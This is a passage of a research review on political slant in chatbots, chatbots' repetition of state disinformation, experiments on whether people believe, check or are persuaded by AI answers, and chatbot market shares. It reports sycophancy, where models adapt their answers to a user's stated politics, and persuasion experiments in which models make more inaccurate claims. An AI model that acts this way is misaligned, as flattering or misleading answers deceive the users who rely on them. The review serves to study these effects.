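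Törnberg and Schimmel argue that sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt their answers to the user, affects even ordinary questionnaires, because models treat an unidentified asker as a left-leaning academic. When the researchers asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time if the asker had not been introduced, 87% if the asker had been introduced as a progressive and 19% if introduced as a conservative. This is suggestive, but a model's guess about what the asker wants may just repeat the answer it was about to give. The researchers also found that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). That is weak evidence, because each model's shift is calculated from its starting position and there are only six models.

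Chatbots still lean left when users ask questions without introducing themselves. But a questionnaire score describes how a model answers one kind of user, and it may not carry over to other tasks. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also had models label news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left articles and 2.0% of far-right ones.

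### Matching requests from opposite sides

Developers prefer tests that resemble ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one request is to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other is to defend the Republicans'. A grading model checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

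A model that wrote equally good essays for both parties would get full marks on this test, even if it answered every survey question as a Democrat would. Variation in quality from one essay to the next could also give a low score to a model with no overall lean.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude to grade it. GPT-5 gave the same verdict as Claude on 92% of the pairs checked, so favouritism in the grading probably isn't a large problem. A bigger problem is that Anthropic ran Claude with its usual instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably change the scores.

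Claude has since improved without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports scores of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, and 94.9% for its predecessor. The gain came from requests for persuasion and for humorous stories that argue a political position. With scores this high, the test can no longer distinguish well between the best models.

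OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions on each, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's language. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 respectively. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

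Charged liberal questions made the answers more biased than charged conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel found a larger shift on the conservative side, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. A model that already picks the left-leaning option on a questionnaire can't move much further left, but it can always use stronger language in free text.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about subjects such as recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, for example, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

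### Ratings by readers of both parties

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of chatbot answers. The answers came from 24 models from eight companies, responding to 30 political questions, and were shown without the models' names. Across 180,126 evaluations, both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models favour Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that readers saw a left lean in nearly every model's answer on 18 of the 30 questions. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, particularly among Republicans.

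The agreement between the parties is the study's best evidence, because partisan suspicion can't easily explain why Democrats also saw a lean towards their own side. But readers may miss what an answer omits, or take an accurate statement as partisan because one party repeats it more often.

Comparing the three methods gives a surprising result. Lower numbers in the middle column are further to the left.

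| Model | Political Compass Test, from −2 to +2 (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Even-handedness on paired requests (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.42 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | between −1.18 and −1.10 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | between −1.18 and −1.10 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 | −1.23 (Flash) | 97% (Pro) |

Llama was closest to the centre on the questionnaire and the least even-handed with paired requests. Gemini was the reverse, although the two tests used different versions of it. Readers rated Google's models the most neutral. The results probably differ because a questionnaire forces the model to choose an option, while an open question lets it describe several views. The paired requests and the readers' ratings are more relevant to someone who wants an overview of a debate, and the questionnaire is more relevant to someone who asks the chatbot which side is right.

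### Whether models favour their home countries

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Elon Musk's Grok, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They collected the ratings over three days in March 2025.

Mistral didn't rate Emmanuel Macron higher than the other models did. Grok gave Volodymyr Zelensky high marks at a time when Musk was criticising him. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping much higher than the three Western models did, but it rated Macron higher still. Among the countries and territories, it gave its best ratings to Taiwan and Japan and its worst to China and Russia. DeepSeek therefore favours China only in comparison with the other models.

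DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and China also rose when the questions were in Chinese, which fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that state media has more influence on answers in that language. DeepSeek's output showed signs of deliberate restrictions too. Its reasoning before rating Xi described the topic as highly sensitive and included the phrase "avoiding commentary on domestic policies". Its final answer expressed support for Xi's leadership.

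Chang and colleagues then tested whether a favourable view of a leader makes a model more likely to accept falsehoods about him. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard each leader and asked how strongly they agreed with false statements, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The more favourable the assigned view, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. The effect on hostile falsehoods was less consistent, and much weaker in GPT-4o. Because the researchers assigned the views, the experiment mainly shows that the models can play an assigned role consistently, and doesn't establish that DeepSeek's own higher rating of Xi leads it to repeat more falsehoods about him.

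A model's country of origin only roughly predicts its behaviour. In the recipe test by Gorovaia and colleagues, the four Chinese models made similar choices when asked to translate into the language of an unnamed "enemy" or "aggressor". But when GPT-5 did translate, its choices were closer to those of the Chinese models than to those of the other American models.

### Which news sites the answers cite

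A chatbot that searches the web can also favour some viewpoints through the sites it relies on, an effect OpenAI deliberately left out of its test. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations in answers that people received on a public comparison site between March and May 2025. The answers came from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

About 9% of the citations went to news outlets, and a few outlets received a large share of these. The cited outlets leaned left, but low-credibility ones were rare. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited the Times of India group's site most, and Perplexity's cited the BBC most.

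Yang measures an outlet's political leaning by the audience that shares its links, using a panel of 1.5 million Twitter users matched to voter records. An outlet counts as left-leaning if most of the people who share its links are Democrats, even if its reporting is perfectly neutral.

The lean may also come more from the search engine than from the language model. Yang cites earlier audits that found the same concentration and lean in ordinary Google results. In one study Yang describes, Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o. The AI tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News but returned more low-quality material.

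In 1,534 cases where users preferred one of two answers that both cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets was significantly associated with their choice. These preferences gave chatbot companies little reason to change which outlets their systems cited.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured how unevenly four AI search products spread their citations, using the Gini index, which is 0 if every cited site gets the same number and approaches 1 if one site gets nearly all of them. The overall index was 0.68, as it would be if one of ten sites got 78% of the citations and the other nine split the rest equally. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated at 0.65, followed by Gemini at 0.60, Perplexity at 0.56 and Copilot at 0.49. The index includes only sites that were cited at least once, so it doesn't measure how much of the web the products leave out.

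Chatbots can also favour sources from particular countries. According to Yang's review, when Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai tested Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, it relied heavily on British and American outlets regardless of the language of the question. A Taiwanese voter asking in Chinese would therefore have received answers based largely on foreign reporting.

### False stories from Russia, China and Iran

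Citing a government's outlets is most harmful when the story is false. In the NPR and NewsGuard experiment, chatbots debunked such stories roughly three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search results, while AI summaries did worse. The chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines listed them.

The chatbots sometimes assessed their sources. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story, which suggests that these sources sometimes misled it. Alternatively, it may have cited them more often when few reliable outlets had covered the story.

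Bing's poor result is based on few answers, because it produced summaries for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions. Google produced summaries for 27.

NewsGuard's own earlier results look much worse. In 2024, it found that ten chatbots repeated false stories from a network of fake local news sites about a third of the time. The share of chatbot answers containing false claims about the news rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*.

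Differences in method could explain most of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's 2025 prompts were malicious, meaning they were written to get around the chatbot's safeguards, while NPR used only neutral and leading questions. If the chatbots had failed on 25% of NewsGuard's neutral and leading prompts, about the same as the share NPR didn't count as debunked, a 55% failure rate on the malicious prompts would have brought the average to 35%.

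NewsGuard also tested ten products, including less popular ones such as Inflection, which gave false information 57% of the time. NPR tested the six most widely used in the United States. Gemini, which was in both tests, gave false information only 17% of the time in NewsGuard's. Unlike NPR, NewsGuard included health and false claims about companies. NPR reports that NewsGuard and Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, had found a similar range of failure rates when they audited some of the same chatbots with similar claims. The more favourable verdict in 2026 therefore comes largely from the comparison with search engines, which the earlier audits didn't make.

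### When few pages cover a subject

Chatbots usually do well on events that many outlets have reported. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that NewsGuard asked ten of them about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, and all but DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces. They did worse with a false story that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainians. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before Russian state media spread the story, the name had been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search for it found mostly the false account. Meta's chatbot and You.com both repeated the story.

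Microsoft researchers call such gaps data voids: subjects on which the available information is scarce, missing or very poor. Suppose 20 web pages repeat a false claim and 1,000 sound pages cover the same subject. If a chatbot retrieves five of these pages at random, an average of 0.1 will contain the false claim. With only two sound pages, the average rises to 4.5. Real systems rank pages by relevance and reputation, which helps, but they can't retrieve sound pages that don't exist.

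A shortage of reliable sources can mislead people even without propaganda. If the only pages about a small company are its own, a chatbot's description of it will probably read like its advertising. A subject with a few bad pages may also be more dangerous than one with none, because the chatbot can summarise the bad pages. When a search finds nothing, Jung and Gonen noticed, consumer chatbots often decline to answer.

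Some groups fill these gaps on purpose. The Pravda network, about 150 sites run from Moscow, republishes Russian claims in tens of thousands of articles a week. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network targets chatbots more than human readers. In March 2025 ten chatbots repeated its claims a third of the time. By May some had stopped citing its sites but still repeated the claims from other pages. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for blocking such claims and so has an interest in the problem looking serious.

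Voids differ between languages. In January 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in the other languages it tested. All three languages have plenty of web pages, so they are more likely to be short of fact checks and independent reporting than of text. Chatbots can sometimes fill a void by searching across languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only on a Turkish page. The chatbot found the page and summarised it for him in English.

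Wack's working paper supports the general explanation, since it found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Tests like NPR's may understate the problem because they use stories a fact-checker has already investigated, so they can't measure how chatbots handle falsehoods nobody has looked into.

### Equal space or weight by evidence

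Balance can mean giving each side equal space and equally good arguments, which is close to what Anthropic's paired requests measure. It can also mean following the evidence. In response to NPR's findings, OpenAI pointed to its rules for models, which favour "positions with the strongest scientific support".

Russia shelled the Ukrainian monastery, so a chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that Ukraine bombed it would mislead readers. Evidence can't settle whether abortion should be legal, because people who accept the same facts still disagree about it. Many questions involve both facts and values. Research can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but whether the higher pay is worth the lost jobs depends on what people value.

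Anthropic's guidelines for Claude require it to be factually accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This seems the most workable rule, but people can still disagree about whether a consensus exists. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

The two standards also conflict over sources. Suppose that 70 of 100 reliable outlets have mostly Democratic audiences and 30 have mostly Republican ones. A system that picks among them at random will cite the first group about 70% of the time. To give each side half the citations, it would have to cite each outlet with a mostly Republican audience more than twice as often as each of the others. Critics could call either result biased, and Yang's finding that AI search prefers outlets that are both high-quality and left-leaning does not rule out either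 complaint.

Omissions are even harder to assess for slant. In a Fox News report, the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, complained about chatbots' answers on Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate. Asked for the latest major developments involving him, three chatbots largely ignored the controversy over deleted Reddit posts in which he appeared to mock a wounded soldier. Gemini mentioned that he had been on the cover of *Time*. Voters might well want to know about the posts, but to show a partisan slant, the group would need to ask the same question about Republicans in comparable trouble and find that the chatbots left out less.

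For now, the companies mostly decide what counts as balanced. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the study of readers' ratings, notes that the Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias" but hasn't explained how to measure such bias. The essay considers two futures, one in which chatbots with different political views compete openly and another in which a few billionaires control what people read. Axios expects companies to build partisan products because customers will pay for them. A single chatbot can already have a similar effect. The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave mostly Democratic or mostly Republican answers depending on one sentence about the user's politics.

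## Experiments on whether people notice and believe wrong answers

A false or slanted answer misleads a person only if they see it, believe it and don't check it. Audits examine only the answers, so researchers have to study how people respond to them.

### Seeing an AI answer

According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults say they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. How often a summary appears depends on the search. Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries on Google in each of seven countries for *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). Google showed a summary for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. It showed one for about half of the health queries, but for 1% of those that mentioned Covid.

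People are therefore most likely to see a summary when they ask a question, which is also when they are least likely to know the answer.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They chose questions hard enough that the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

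In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Given one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities, which participants didn't see, ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be right.

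A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and more confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A longer explanation can therefore make a chatbot's wrong answer more convincing.

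Trusting the model was reasonable, though. On the multiple-choice questions, participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some had access to advice from a model called Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers used questions that the model almost always got wrong so that they could separate sensible reliance from misplaced reliance.

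In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with access to it declined 6%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 but lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. When the advice appeared automatically, as a search summary does, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

The researchers deliberately chose a model that would fail, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads people in practice. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

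Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used reasoning puzzles instead and secretly controlled whether the AI answered correctly. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, in an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the AI followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8%. They rejected wrong advice nearly three times as often as correct advice, so they noticed some errors, but they missed most of them.

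### Whether experience teaches people whom to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

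When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and on the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Participants generally trusted the chatbot from the start, and their trust fell only when they had evidence against it.

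The questions were so difficult that 90 students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. People would probably notice errors more easily in subjects they know well, but they usually ask chatbots about other subjects.

In another experiment, by Jones and colleagues, participants relied on chatbots 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. This seems to contradict Li and Aral, who showed 4,927 US adults identical information labelled either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the version labelled AI-generated less, though one of the study's statistical checks didn't confirm the difference. The two studies also measured different things, since a label may make people more cautious, while a chatbot that replies to each objection can persuade them.

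### Whether people check

The best evidence on whether people check AI answers comes from browsing records. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
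|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained when the researchers accounted for the length and type of query and for individual habits. The summaries may still not have caused the differences, because Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need only a quick answer. The team also recreated the search pages in April, so it may have misclassified some searches whose summaries had appeared or disappeared since March.

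Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment to test whether Google's AI summaries cause people to click on fewer ordinary results. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered a summary, people made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search if the summary was shown and 0.61 if it was hidden. The summaries reduced these clicks by 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

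In a Reuters Institute report quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. Chatbot users may check more often than people who glance at a search summary, but people tend to overstate their good habits.

People who doubt a summary may check it without clicking a link, by going straight to a site they trust. Others may reasonably stop at the summary, for example when looking up an actor's age. Neither browsing study recorded whether the summaries were right, so we don't know whether people click more often when a summary is wrong.

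### From a slanted answer to a changed opinion

Accepting a wrong answer to a quiz question is different from changing one's mind about a public issue. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none.

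Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would give the average reader of a summary a more favourable (or more hostile) view than about 60% of the people who saw none. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported. Summaries that stressed benefits had effects on those two measures that were too small to distinguish from chance.

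A slanted system can influence people even when they haven't asked it for information. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 participants across two experiments wrote about public issues, some with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. The opinions of those who used this assistant moved towards its position. The news aggregator page *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and reports that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants didn't notice the slant. The researchers had introduced it on purpose, and a slant that comes from training data might be weaker or less consistent.

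The largest study of persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which in most cases the researchers had told to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Those who had such a conversation moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side than those who did not. The researchers contacted participants in one experiment again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

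Models persuaded people most when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was simply told to be persuasive. But the claims also became less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate with the instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% with other instructions.

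False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model that generates more facts runs out of ones it can state reliably.

These models were used to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't, but one comparison is still relevant to unintended effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. If they are right, an ordinary product update can make a chatbot more convincing and less accurate without anyone intending it.

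### When chatbots leave people better informed

The same influence can correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues, cited by Jones and colleagues, found in 2024 that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the benefit depends on the model arguing for the truth. In Jones and colleagues' own experiments, chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for a true answer only if participants were already very confident in their own answer.

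AI search can also save time without making people worse informed. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which people using AI search finished in half the time and made fewer queries than people using ordinary search. The two groups were similarly accurate when the model was right. But people may not notice when the model is wrong. In a car-choice experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), people reported a more satisfying experience with AI search even when their decisions were less accurate.

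Shaw and Nave's puzzles provide a rough estimate of the balance between help and harm. Access to the AI raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the questions, the average change in percentage points is

25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15

This is positive whenever *a* is above 37.5%. An AI that was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, although it would still mislead people on some of the questions it got wrong. The calculation applies only to puzzles like these. It assumes that every error is equally harmful and that people wouldn't otherwise consult a better source.

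Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public tried to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. With help from leading models, they did no better than people using their usual resources, and worse than the models did alone. Some of the errors therefore arose in the exchange between user and model, and tests of the model alone would miss them.

### Warnings, expressed uncertainty and visible sources

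General warnings are the easiest remedy for a company to add, but the evidence that they work is weak. Blanchard and colleagues report that the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how much medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of a specific falsehood. Particle.news reports that warnings about bias didn't meaningfully help users of the slanted writing assistant either. Specific warnings look more promising. In a study of three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail.

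Courts have disagreed about whether disclaimers protect a company from liability. These experiments suggest that a general disclaimer does little to protect the reader.

A chatbot's wording could instead reflect its confidence in each answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by analysing only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's ratings were then closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, probably because they had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with, whereas outside the experiment they could have looked it up.

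Li and Aral tested colour-coding, a less precise method. They highlighted passages in orange where the model's confidence was low and, for some participants, also used green where it was high. Both versions reduced trust in the whole answer, which would help if the answer was false but could make people distrust a true one. This effect may also give companies a commercial reason to hide uncertainty.

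In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), visible sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Li and Aral found that references increased trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or not, including when links were broken or invented. Both results can hold, because the first study measured whether people relied on the right answers and the second measured how much they trusted a page of search results. Sources can help people who open them but mislead people who take their presence as proof. The 1% click rate suggests that most readers of search summaries take their presence as proof.

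Blanchard and colleagues report that adding explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers and led them to ask fewer follow-up questions.

A user can also ask the chatbot to recheck its evidence, but none of the 18 studies in that review tested this. The closest finding is that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. Asking again might expose a guess, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently the second time, but it wouldn't expose an error that the chatbot repeats every time.

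### Paying people to be right

Some people might accept wrong answers because being wrong has no consequences for them. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one. Participants lost nothing by declining. The table gives the results from 843 people, with reminders of the payments before every question.

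| | No AI, no payments | No AI, payments | AI, no payments | AI, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With payments, people asked the AI for advice less often and gave more correct answers. They still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without AI, even though the payments made a bad guess costly. Stakes larger than ten cents might have a larger effect.

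Adding feedback seems to help more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The rate at which people rejected wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. But Jones and colleagues also found that people learned to ignore a bad adviser when they got feedback, and otherwise trusted it.

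Ordinary users rarely get feedback so quickly. A user given the wrong opening hours for a restaurant will find out on arriving, but one given a false account of a politician's record may never find out.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers or students, and many had no personal interest in the questions. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia answers. This was necessary to measure their judgement, but it removed the most important check. Conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers doubt that people would choose to debate politics with a chatbot for that long outside a study. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how easily chatbots mislead people.

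The experiments may also understate how much people believe wrong answers. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year, mostly with good results, may trust it more than a new user does after five conversations. Most of the experiments measured beliefs within minutes. The one-month follow-up tested deliberate political persuasion, so it didn't measure how long people remember a false fact from a search summary, or whether the effects of many small exposures add up.

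The models tested also become outdated quickly. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are several generations old, and newer models make fewer errors on many tests. Readers may find it harder to spot the remaining errors if they rarely see any, but testing that would require experiments in which wrong answers are rare. In most of these studies, researchers made wrong answers common so they would have enough to measure.

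Few studies observe checking directly. Blanchard and colleagues classified all 18 of the studies they reviewed as examining whether people relied on the AI, but only six as examining whether they verified its answers. Agarwal and Sen's field experiment did follow people's own searches for two weeks, but it didn't test what they believed afterwards.

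## How few systems people use and how alike their answers are

In October 2026, three chatbots received 93% of web visits to the seven largest: ChatGPT had 56.6%, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. These figures come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, so a single fault in it could affect a large part of the public. Checking a doubtful answer with a rival chatbot helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

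### Why estimates of ChatGPT's share differ

Estimates of ChatGPT's share range from 46% to 92%, mostly because they measure different things. Nolan (2026) reports that Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, put it at 46.4% at the end of May 2026, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. Digital Today gives the monthly users from the same study as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by its share gives about 2.4 billion, so the shares seem to be fractions of all the assistants' users added together. If so, someone who uses two assistants is counted twice, and the proportion of chatbot users who use ChatGPT must be higher than 46.4%.

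Graphite, a marketing company, counts web visits and mobile app sessions together. ChatGPT had more than 81% of the 76 billion sessions it counted across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The apps explain most of the gap between this figure and Momentic's. ChatGPT had about 5.9 billion of the 10.3 billion web visits that month to the seven chatbots Momentic tracks. Subtracting these web visits from Graphite's totals leaves ChatGPT with roughly 55 billion of 66 billion app sessions, or 84%.

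Web traffic figures miss a lot of generative AI use. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) counts 655 million unique visitors to all generative AI websites in the year to May 2026, about half of ChatGPT's reported weekly users. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Similarweb's web data leave out the faster-growing apps.

App sessions are harder to check than web visits. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, an earlier edition of the study, compared Similarweb's web estimates with eight sites' own records but had no such records for apps. A web visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, while an app session has no fixed cut-off, so several quick looks at a phone may count as several sessions. Graphite also discloses that its chief executive, who wrote the study, has a financial interest in showing that AI is large. App estimates can also differ between firms. Apptopia put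 Grok's share of the chatbot app market at 15.2% in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026), while Sensor Tower put it below 5% in May.

The 92% figure measures the visits that chatbots send to other websites, according to a comparison by Something Inc. It is weak evidence of where people read answers, because it leaves out conversations that end without a click.

One simple measure of concentration is the chance that two visits picked at random go to the same chatbot, which equals the sum of the squared shares. Momentic's October figures give 0.566² + 0.247² + 0.117² plus four tiny terms, or about 40%, down from about 64% in May 2025, when ChatGPT had 79% of visits. Graphite puts ChatGPT's share at 81%, which gives at least 66%, down from at least 79% in late 2025, when it put the share at 89%. Use has therefore spread out by both sets of figures, though much less when app sessions are counted.

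The leader also varies by country. Gemini is slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Italy, and DeepSeek has 73% of visits to the seven chatbots in China. Momentic notes that Chinese assistants outside its ranking, such as Doubao, are larger than DeepSeek there. The ranking also omits Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's apps, and most Copilot use, which happens inside Windows and Microsoft's office software.

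None of these figures includes the AI summaries in Google's search results, which 60% of US adults told Pew they ever read. Google has said it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If 18% of them produced a summary, as in Pew's study of American browsing in March 2025, Google would show about 75 billion summaries a month, nearly as many as there are chatbot sessions. This estimate is rough because it applies an American percentage from 2025 to the whole world, and people don't always read the summaries they are shown. Search and chatbot use are also hard to compare reliably, and Southern (2026) reports in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that Graphite's updated report no longer compares AI used for search with search engines for this reason.

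### Products that share a model or its training text

Market figures list products, but several products can run on one developer's model. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to DuckDuckGo's AI tools, which use OpenAI's models among others, may get a second answer from the same model.

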